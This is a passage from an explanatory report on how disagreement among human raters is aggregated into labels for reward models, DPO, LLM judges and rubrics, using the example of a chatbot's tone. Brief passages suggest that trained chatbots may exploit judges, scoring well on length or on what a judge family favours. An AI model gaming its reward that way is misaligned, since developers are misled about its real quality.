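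The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels that matched the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the matched spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the random set was nearly as accurate. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was by far the least accurate.

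They then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
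| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models learn different aspects of quality from different levels of agreement. The high-agreement model matched the experts best on facts, while the spread model did best on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. But they also say that the random and spread sets had a similar mix of agreement, and the models trained on them scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. If similar training data can produce such different results, some of the other differences in the table may also be due to chance.

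The accuracy results are easier to trust, though the spread and random sets had an advantage because the researchers also drew the test comparisons at random. They advise aiming for good agreement while leaving room for informed disagreement. They also suggest labelling the easy pairs automatically and saving human raters for harder judgements, including tone.

### Averaging scores

When raters give scores, a developer can take the mean, which uses every rating and avoids most ties. The mean suits a question like "How much concern does the reply express?", where a 2 and a 4 may be imprecise readings of the same level of concern.

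Averaging works badly when raters split into two camps. Suppose the developer asks raters whether the gentle reply shows too little concern (−1), about the right amount (0) or too much (+1). If half answer "too little" and half answer "too much", the average is 0, or "about right", which no rater chose. The developer would get the same label if every rater had thought the reply was fine.

Rounding an average can also determine whether a pair is used for training. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference are rounded averages of the three closest ratings. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with a gap of more than two points, which they thought might be "overly subjective". They also trained the reward model without pairs whose averages rounded to zero.

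Together, these steps ensure that all three retained raters favoured the same reply for every pair in the training data. The scale has no zero, so three ratings that favour different replies can be within two points of each other only if each is −1 or +1. Their average is then one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded.

The results can be odd. If three raters answer −1, +1 and +1, the pair drops out, although two thirds of the raters prefer the second reply. If five raters answer −1, −1, +1, +1 and +1, the three closest ratings are all +1, so the pair stays in and counts as unanimous, although only 60% of the raters prefer the second reply.

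Dropping the "overly subjective" pairs may do little harm in a dataset about substance. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons raters gave for their choices. About 90% of the reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness and clarity, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers had told raters to concentrate on substance, and they take these figures as a sign that the instruction worked. In a dataset about tone, dropping such pairs could remove most of what the developer wanted to learn.

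### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A developer might want to give more weight to the votes of more careful raters, but it is hard to identify them without an answer key. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a solution in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' "true response" from recorded answers, and their model has been widely used in crowdsourcing since the field began.

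The model assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody can see. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each possible answer for each possible truth. A careless rater might call 30% of the truly cold replies warm, for instance. *DAiSEE* (2016), which describes a dataset of video clips, lays out the procedure:

1. Estimate the most likely correct answer for each item from everyone's labels.
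2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the error rates are low enough or the algorithm has run a set number of times.

The result is a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. The score of each possible answer k is:

score(k) = ln P(k) + Σ ln P(rater's vote | the true answer is k)

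The first term is how common the answer is overall, and the sum runs over the raters. When two answers are equally common and a rater is right with probability a, her vote has weight ln(a / (1 − a)). This is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. If the 90% rater chooses the gentle reply and two 60% raters choose the brisk one, the gentle reply wins and has an 80% chance of being the true answer.

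For a factual question, this method can be a clear improvement on majority vote. The question of whether a reply mentions the applicant's disappointment has a true answer, or nearly so, and a rater who keeps getting it wrong deserves less weight. *DAiSEE*, which used the method to label 9,068 clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, is a less certain case. Observers can disagree about whether a person looks bored, but there is at least a fact about whether the person was bored.

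It is much less clear that a hidden true answer exists for which reply has the better tone. If there isn't one, the method still produces an answer, and it can reverse the votes of raters with a minority taste. Suppose five raters each judge hundreds of pairs of replies, with one gentle and one brisk reply in each pair. Three raters choose the gentle reply 90% of the time, and the other two choose the brisk one 90% of the time. The majority usually favours the gentle reply, so the algorithm treats that as the true answer. It then estimates that the two dissenters are right only 10% of the time, which gives their votes a weight of −2.20. Because the weight is negative, when one of them chooses the brisk reply, the algorithm counts that vote as evidence for the gentle one.

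That would be sensible if the two raters had confused the buttons, but their votes would look the same if they disliked being comforted by a machine. Removing raters who often disagree with others has a similar but less extreme effect. *HelpSteer2* reports that a contractor removed ratings from people who "consistently had low agreement with others", and that filtering at all stages excluded about half of the ratings. Its creators recognised that some differences come from individual preferences, and set their cut-off for disagreement with that in mind.

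The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares this to one signal reaching several receivers, each with its own static. But raters from the same pool may make the same errors. If most of them mistake length for care, the algorithm will assign them high accuracy and give less weight to the few who noticed that a long reply was cold.

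Finally, the method needs many ratings from each person, because a full confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 20 separate numbers to estimate per rater. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes simpler versions that give each rater one reliability score. These need less data and suit comparisons, where "the reply on the left" means something different for every pair. But even one score is hard to estimate for a crowdworker who rates only five replies.

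### Soft labels

A developer can also record the vote as a fraction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, define a soft label as the share of raters who prefer one reply to the other, so a 3–2 vote becomes 0.6. They note that a substantial fraction of comparisons in recent datasets have split votes, which standard methods reduce to a single majority label.

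A soft label from five raters is still a rough estimate. If 60% of the population prefers A, the label will be exactly 0.6 about 35% of the time, and it will favour B in the same 32% of cases as a majority vote. But most of those errors are mild, with a label of 0.4 where a majority vote would give 0. Errors in soft labels also cancel out over many similar pairs, because the labels average 0.6, while majority labels average 0.68. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* also mentions getting soft labels by asking each rater for a probability.

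*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels are the more natural target because models' predictions are already probabilities. When raters systematically disagree, the spread of their answers describes human judgement better than any one answer does. The paper gives the example of politeness, citing earlier research in which raters' demographics influenced what they considered polite.

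Evidence that soft labels produce better models is mixed, and none of the following experiments concerns tone. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about finding arguments that leave a premise unstated. Raters disagreed most about the implicit cases, and majority voting tended to label these as containing no such argument. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases in the test set, while one trained on soft labels found 70.6%. But the researchers also changed the training objective, and they say they can't attribute the gain to the labels alone.

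*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from soft labels in detecting sexism in Arabic comments. The labels did more to change which comments the models and raters agreed on than to improve their overall agreement. The models were also poor at recognising which comments people would disagree about, doing only slightly better than a simple word-count method.

The best choice of label can also depend on the number of raters. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared soft labels with training on individual votes, for example by drawing one rater's answer at random for each item at the start of every pass through the data. On images that many people had labelled, individual votes gave better results than soft labels when only a few votes per image were used, and the two did equally well with the full set. A developer with three raters per reply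 may therefore do better to train on the separate votes, and can still calculate any other label from them later.

### Five rules on the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried several of these rules on one set of ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five exchanges on gender-related topics. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so some were abusive. Participants rated every reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, which gave 27,375 ratings. Emotional awareness, the quality closest to warmth, meant correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account.

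Each of the 1,761 exchanges had about three raters, and for any given quality their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases. The 85% figure includes cases where one rater gave a 4 and another a 5, so it overstates how far apart they were. But chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was still low, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups the researchers examined.

Some groups also saw more emotional awareness in the replies than others did. The odds ratios were 1.27 for conservative participants compared with liberals, and 1.44 for Black participants compared with White participants. If half of White participants' ratings said that a reply was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.44 would mean that about 59% of Black participants' ratings did. With liberals at 50%, conservatives would be at about 56%. The paper's abstract states that conservatives' ratings were 27.9%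 higher and Black participants' 44% higher, but both figures come from odds ratios, and the 27.9% is for sensitivity. Gender, age and country made no significant difference for emotional awareness.

Gaps like these can easily disappear in a majority vote. Black participants made up 12.6% of the sample, so they would be the majority on only about 4% of randomly drawn three-person panels.

The researchers then trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1.

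| Rule | Labels to train on | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | About 260 | −0.039 |

(The last count is an estimate from the share of items with no disagreement.)

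Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters provides meaningful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

But the training sets were not the same size. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did, and about 20 times as many as the unanimous set. The poor result for unanimous items may be largely due to having less data. Size can't fully explain the 53%, though, because averaging also left one label per item and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

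The success of averaging also casts doubt on the researchers' explanation, because an average doesn't preserve disagreement. It turns a 1 and a 5 into a 3. But averaging, like keeping every rating, lets each rater's answer affect the training data. Majority voting often didn't, because three people using a five-point scale frequently have no majority, and two people who disagree never have one. In those cases the rule picked one of the tied answers at random, which probably explains why it did little better than using the first rater's answer. The experiment gives a good reason to use every rating, but it doesn't show that the dissenting ratings were especially valuable.

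When the researchers converted the five-point ratings to three points, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.225, and with a yes-or-no scale it fell to 0.198. This comparison calls for similar caution because the yes-or-no version left out the neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The comparison of rules also measured only toxicity, as judged by a single language model, and treated lower toxicity as always better. Two human experts checked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with them 85% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the models trained on every rating came closer to what the dissenting participants wanted. They also did not compare the rules on emotional awareness, where people may disagree about the right amount and more isn't always better.

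In another experiment, training models on the emotional awareness ratings raised their scores for emotional awareness by 0.083. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised those scores by 0.068, and the difference was not significant. The models may therefore have learned little from participants' emotional awareness ratings beyond not being abusive.

### When several replies are acceptable

All these rules are meant for developers who want to know which reply is better. But raters may think both are fine, as Jia and colleagues' two annotators nearly always did. If raters have to choose one, the other is labeled as worse even though they found it acceptable.

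Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia, which they chose for its mix of ethnic, religious and regional groups. They based prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as whether a private company should use the Malay language. Three language models each wrote one reply to every prompt. Three participants then marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could accept any number of the three replies and were told that there was no single correct answer. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

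On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Choosing a single winner would discard at least one other reply with majority support. It would also distort how popular the replies seemed overall. Replies in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, but participants had accepted B 220 times, A 212 times and C 193 times. Replies tied for first on 44 prompts, so A's lead may be due in large part to how the researchers broke ties.

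Chua and colleagues argue that disagreement in a plural society can reflect different valid viewpoints, and that a single reward hides them. The 79% seems to support this, but our own arithmetic, which is not in the paper, suggests that it could arise without any distinct viewpoints. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. Suppose that each of them had accepted each reply independently with that probability:

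1. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given reply is 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72.
2. The chance that at least two of three replies reach that majority is 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.80.

If people accepted replies at random, about 80% of prompts would therefore have several replies that a majority accepted. On a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had at least two replies that all three participants accepted. Random acceptance would give about 18%, a difference of only three or four prompts.

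The study shows that accepting one reply doesn't usually mean rejecting the others. Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of cases, and each of the 20 accepted more than one per prompt on average. A developer who collects only forced choices would miss this. But the 79% alone does not show that the replies appealed to distinct cultural viewpoints.

Chua and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants were accepting replies indiscriminately. They found no link between how many replies a participant accepted and how often that participant's choices matched the majority's. But random acceptance would also produce little or no link, so the finding doesn't rule this out.

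The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On the question about Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a reply with practical advice for corporate life. Two also accepted another reply, which they valued for explaining the tension between national identity and private-sector habits. These reasons are coherent, but the researchers present them as illustrations, not as a count. To show that groups with different viewpoints accept different replies, they would need to find that people with a shared background tend to accept the same ones. That would take many more than three participants per prompt, assigned by background instead of at random.

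## Training a model on the labels

Even if a developer keeps the votes of the two raters who preferred the brisk reply, those votes can end up having almost no effect on what the chatbot writes after training. Their effect depends on the loss, the formula that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels, and on how hard the developer then trains the chatbot to score well.

### The loss for one comparison

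Let d be the gentle reply's score minus the brisk reply's. Let t be the label, which is 1 if it favours the gentle reply, 0 if it favours the brisk one, and a fraction if it is a soft label. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a share σ(d) of raters will prefer the gentle reply, and the usual loss is:

L = −t × ln σ(d) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − σ(d))

Training lowers the loss by following its slope, which turns out to be very simple:

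dL/dd = σ(d) − t

This is the predicted share minus the label. If the prediction is below the label, training widens the gap between the scores, and if it is above, training narrows it. For a 3–2 vote, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6:

| Gap d | Predicted share σ(d) | Push with majority label (1 − σ(d)) | Push with soft label (0.6 − σ(d)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
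| 0.405 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.35 |

With the majority label, training keeps widening the score gap d by smaller and smaller amounts, because σ(d) never quite reaches 1. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the model has to score thousands of other pairs with the same parameters. With the soft label, d settles at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and training reduces it if it goes any higher.

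A developer can also train on the five votes separately. Three votes have t = 1 and two have t = 0, so the slopes add up to:

3 × (σ(d) − 1) + 2 × σ(d) = 5 × (σ(d) − 0.6)

Training on five separate votes and training on one soft label have the same optimum, a gap of 0.405. The two methods can take different paths to it, which may be why Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got different results from them when they had only a few votes per image.

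Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each reply. Two votes for the gentle reply, one for the brisk reply and two ties therefore give a label of 0.6, the same as a 3–2 vote, although only one rater preferred the brisk reply.

Developers can use this loss for different purposes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that standard training treats raters as interchangeable measures of a single true score. It aims instead to reproduce the observed vote shares, and measures success by the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. For the 3–2 pair, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally accurate in the usual sense, because both pick the majority's favourite, but their squared errors against the observed share of 0.6 are 0.008 and 0.152.

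### One rater per comparison

Preference datasets often have only one vote per pair, so every label is 0 or 1. A model could still learn a 60% preference from such data if it saw many similar pairs, because their labels would average to 0.6. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works in practice.

One study tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs of replies, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators sorted the prompts into those with a single correct answer and those with several, and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The correlation between the model's predictions and the averaged estimates was 0.802 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.572 for the 106 with several.

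Part of this gap comes from unfamiliar data, since more of the subjective prompts came from the two datasets the model had not trained on. On the familiar datasets alone, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, a smaller difference that could be due to chance in samples of 40 and 66. The "group preference" also came from three people guessing what ten others would prefer, rather than from a real vote. Padmakumar and colleagues say that asking for guesses gave more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preferences. Still, if all three misjudged what people like, the test would count a correct model as wrong.

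To fix this, they had a language model cast ten synthetic votes on every training pair and calculate a margin, m, that is 1 if the votes are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The new loss is −ln σ(d − m). It raised the correlation for subjective prompts from 0.572 to 0.626 and left the correlation for other prompts almost unchanged.

A 6–4 split gives a margin of m = 0.2, and the push to widen the gap d is 1 − σ(d − 0.2), which never reaches zero. At the start of training it is 0.55, compared with 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 under the ordinary loss. So the method gives more weight to pairs with more agreement but, unlike a soft label, doesn't train the model to settle at 60%. The synthetic votes may also not match people's judgments, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can stand in for a varied population is mixed. They present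 the method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford more human votes.

### How a 60:40 taste becomes 98:2

Suppose that everything has gone well so far, and the reward model gives the gentle reply a lead of exactly 0.405. The developer now trains the chatbot to earn a high score while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The standard objective is:

average reward − β × KL

KL (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how much that movement costs. Suppose the chatbot can give only the two replies and starts out equally likely to give either. If π is its new probability of giving the gentle one:

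1. The average reward is π × d, plus a constant.
2. The KL term is π × ln(2π) + (1 − π) × ln(2(1 − π)).
3. Setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives d = β × ln(π / (1 − π)).
4. The odds of the gentle reply are therefore e^(d/β).

With d = 0.405 and β = 0.1, the odds of the gentle reply are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. Out of 1,000 people who write in after missing a deadline, about 983 will get the gentle reply and 17 the brisk one, although 40% of raters preferred the brisk one.

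*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result that training with a penalty of β raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β, so a penalty of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power.

| Raters who prefer the gentle reply | Odds after training, β = 0.1 | Share of gentle replies |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
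| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 80% | About a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, if raters split 51:49 between two tones, the model would use the majority's preferred tone 98% of the time.

This makes the choice between soft and majority labels less important than it seemed. Majority votes from panels of five turn a 60:40 split into a gap of about 0.77, which gives odds of roughly 2,100 to 1. The brisk reply would then appear 0.05% of the time instead of 1.7%, a difference few users would notice.

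The chatbot's starting point also matters, because training multiplies the starting odds of a gentle reply by 58. A model that began by writing 100 brisk replies for every gentle one would still write more brisk ones afterwards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the raters think of it. Removing the penalty reduces variety further, because the best strategy is then to give the top-scoring reply every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

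These formulas describe the end point of perfect training, which real training may not reach. But the 2024 paper also reports that minority preferences collapsed in its experiments with two small language models, and Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect in prose. When they asked a model for very short stories about a doctor after standard preference training, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

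Whether sharpening is a fault depends on why the 40% voted as they did. If those votes were mistakes, sharpening is useful because it removes noise, as Slocum and colleagues accept. If they reflected real preferences, mixing the tones in proportion to the votes isn't clearly better. Suppose users split 60:40 like the raters, and the chatbot can't tell which tone each user prefers. Always giving the gentle reply pleases 60% of them, while giving it at random 60% of the time pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The case for keeping some variety is that otherwise the same 40% of users get the wrong tone every time. Variety also matters more for stories and opinions, where a user may want several different answers.

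Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point and another, with weight α, that rewards variety. The exponent becomes 1/α, so if the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, α = 1 would produce the two replies in a 60:40 ratio. Their best experimental results came from values of α between 1 and its value in standard training, because text quality began to fall when they rewarded variety too heavily.

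### Scoring qualities separately

Regression is the main alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss. A regression model reads one reply and predicts the scores that raters gave it, and training minimises the squared error:

L = (predicted score − raters' score)²

The model can have a separate output for each quality. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a regression model with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these is warmth, but a developer with ratings of how much concern each reply expresses could add an output for that.

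This would be useful for tone because the outputs have a fixed meaning. A helpfulness score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", whereas the best Bradley-Terry model in the same paper gave test replies scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer could therefore reward replies for being close to a chosen level of concern, so that both cloying and cold replies lose points. People still have to rate the replies, and somebody has to choose the level and decide how to weigh concern against correctness.

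Wang and colleagues published the first comparison of the two losses on matched data. They had raters both score and compare the same replies, then trained 70-billion-parameter models on these labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
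| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which reply won | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, counting "much better" three times and "better" twice | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

(A further adjustment to the last model's weights brought it to 94.1.)

The best versions of the two methods did about equally well, and combining them did slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using everything the raters said, including how strongly they preferred a reply. This is reassuring for a developer who has one kind of data and can't afford to collect the other. But the comparison provides little evidence about tone, because RewardBench doesn't test it and the researchers had already removed the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

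### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Ali and colleagues used, relies on the fact that the optimal chatbot's probabilities already reveal the rewards behind them. If π is the chatbot's probability of writing a reply and π₀ is its probability before training, the implied reward is:

r = β × ln(π / π₀), plus a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this r into the Bradley-Terry loss, so training directly makes each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. As before, a soft label of 0.6 with β = 0.1 leads to odds of 58 to 1, while a majority label sets no finite limit on the odds.

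*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues against using the vote share as the target. When raters split evenly, a soft label forces the chatbot to balance two acceptable replies, which the researchers consider unnecessary. Their method multiplies the gap between the replies' scores by 2t − 1, where t is the vote share, so an even split has no effect. A 3–2 vote has a weak effect. Its push starts at 0.1, the same as with a soft label, but continues after the prediction reaches 60%.

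The researchers illustrate the problem with a toy task that has 100 possible actions. When the training examples were concentrated on poor actions, a model that matched the vote shares still had a poor action as its most likely choice, while their method favoured good ones. The task used the equivalent of β = 1, and a smaller penalty would probably have moved all the models further from the poor actions. Their method also did better than majority and soft labels on real text, though the vote shares there came from a language model, not people. They and Slocum and colleagues disagree about whether a chatbot should reflect how people divide or write the reply that most people would like.

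DPO uses the same human labels as a reward model, but it learns only from replies that already exist. With a reward model, the chatbot writes new replies as it trains, and the reward model scores each one. Wang and colleagues tried both on the same 70-billion-parameter model. On a test of difficult requests, the model scored 55.7 before training, about 53 after DPO and 85.0 after the better of two methods that used the reward model. A language model graded the replies, and the average reply in another test grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, so the 85.0 may partly reflect higher grades for longer replies. In all these methods, mistaken labels about tone come from human raters. When the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model can also misjudge wording that no rater has seen.

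### Judges that learn to match the raters

A reward model outputs a score without a reason. Developers can instead use a judge, a language model that reads the two replies, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. Early judges were ordinary chatbots prompted for the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known set of instructions that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. Tone is not on the list, which shows that whoever writes the instructions decides much of what the judge considers.

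Newer judges learn by reinforcement learning. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, give the standard reward:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't

The judge writes several verdicts on the same pair, and training makes the reasoning behind the successful ones more likely. Developers train models on arithmetic the same way, but here the answer key is a record of what raters preferred. If the majority chose the gentle reply to the grant applicant, a judge scores 0 for picking the brisk reply on the grounds that she may have only minutes to save her application, even though two of the five raters may have reasoned the same way. Since a correct verdict is defined as one that matches the raters, matching them isn't evidence that the verdict is correct.

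The reward also gives the judge no reason to learn that a vote was close, even if the developer trains on individual votes. Suppose 60% of the votes on pairs like this one favour the gentle reply. A judge that picks it with probability q earns on average:

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

The judge's expected agreement with the raters is highest when its probability of picking the gentle reply, q, is 1, so it learns to pick that reply every time. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the same votes would have trained it to give the gentle reply a 60% probability of being preferred.

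The labels don't have to come from people. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For everyday requests, the worse reply was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request. The judge saw each pair in both orders and earned its full reward only if it picked the better reply both times, which discourages it from favouring a position. The larger judge, with 70 billion parameters, improved in accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one reply was objectively correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs where the label was a real user's preference.

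One explanation is that a judge trained on replies to the wrong request learns about relevance but not about taste. Disagreement among users may also limit how well any judge can predict their preferences. In Whitehouse and colleagues' main comparison, the larger models all scored between 65.6% and 68.0% on users' preferences, while their scores on correctness ranged from 65.7% to 76.5%. Such a limit would produce that pattern, but it can't be confirmed without a figure for how often the users agreed. *J1*'s smaller judge improved on users' preferences, from 56.4% to 60.3%, but it started much lower.

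*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also takes its labels from a model, a "gold-standard judge" that supplies the preferences for both training and testing. The experiment is clean, but a judge that passes the test has matched another model, not human raters. The labels reflect people's views of tone only through what the gold-standard judge learned from people earlier.

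Hong and colleagues trained a judge model using human labels from HelpSteer3-Preference and the sentence or two in which raters explained their choices. They argue that the judge's verdict on a subjective question depends mostly on which criteria it picks, and that rewarding the final verdict doesn't show it where its choice of criteria went wrong. So they gave the rater's explanation to a copy of the judge and trained the judge, which couldn't see the explanation, to make word-by-word predictions similar to the copy's. The words that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the judge's text but accounted for 44% of the difference between the two sets of predictions.

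They also found that some of this guidance did harm. When the explanation made the copy very sure of one particular word, such as "readability", the judge seemed to memorise the word. Ignoring the 70% of positions where the copy's certainty rose most gave the best results. The table shows accuracy for the larger judge, and the last row shows how often the reply that each judge picked from eight pieces of creative writing beat a reference reply:

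| | Reward for matching the label | Learning from explanations | The same, ignoring 70% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics (one of two tests) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Creative writing | 55.6% | 61.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier paper. Their judges scored 90.0 on RewardBench when trained on the raters' choices alone and 88.1 when trained on the written reasons as well. The two papers' results probably differ because Wang and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the raters' explanations, while Hong and colleagues used the explanations only to guide the judge's own reasoning.

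The chat and creative writing results are the ones relevant to tone, and another language model decided which piece of creative writing was better. Hong and colleagues also found that about 35% of the rows they kept from HelpSteer3-Preference were exact duplicates, and that 918 of the 1,553 distinct test rows also appeared in the training data. They removed these, but a judge trained on the original files would look better than it is.

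### Rubrics for tone

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn a rubric's list of criteria into a reward:

reward = Σ (weight of criterion × score on criterion)

A language model usually does the scoring. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that experts inform the criteria, that each criterion make sense on its own, and that factual correctness outweigh style. "Mentions the applicant's disappointment before giving advice" is easy to judge on its own, but "Shows the right amount of concern" isn't, because the right amount depends on the conversation.

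Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by writing a new rubric for every turn of a conversation. Their system, CARE, scores three kinds of empathy: affective (recognising and accepting the user's feelings), cognitive (understanding and reframing the situation) and proactive (helping the user move forward). Suppose the rubric for the grant applicant's first message gives these weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. When she then asks what her email should say, the weights change to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With some invented scores for a gentle and a brisk reply on each occasion:

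| | Affective | Cognitive | Proactive | Reward for first message | Reward for second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle reply | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Brisk reply | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The gentle tone scores much higher at first and slightly lower once the user has moved on to practical matters. A reward model could in principle learn the same pattern from comparisons, but a developer can read the rubric and see why the tone changed.

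CARE relies on human judgement in several places. The researchers chose the three kinds of empathy. The model that writes the rubrics first learned to imitate 1,500 examples that a language model had produced from labelled emotional-support conversations. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies, each labelled by the majority of three human votes. A rubric earned more reward the more clearly it favoured the reply that the majority preferred, and a 2–1 vote counted as much as a unanimous one.

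The results are striking but hard to interpret. On one empathy test, three language models acted as judges, and CARE beat the best earlier method under all of them:

| Judge | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

The judges all rate CARE as better, but their scores for it vary widely. The highest scores came from a model in the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored replies during training, so the chatbot may have learned to write what that family of models rates as empathetic. The human votes shaped the rubrics, but the main comparison includes no human ratings of the finished chatbot.

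Adding up points can also give very different replies the same total. A reply that only comforts the applicant could tie with one that only advises her. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and treats some questions as more revealing than others. On four sets of mostly medical and scientific tasks, the method scored 1.7 points higher than standard training. It assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of higher quality, which fits "mentions the deadline" better than "expresses sympathy", since a reply can express too much sympathy.

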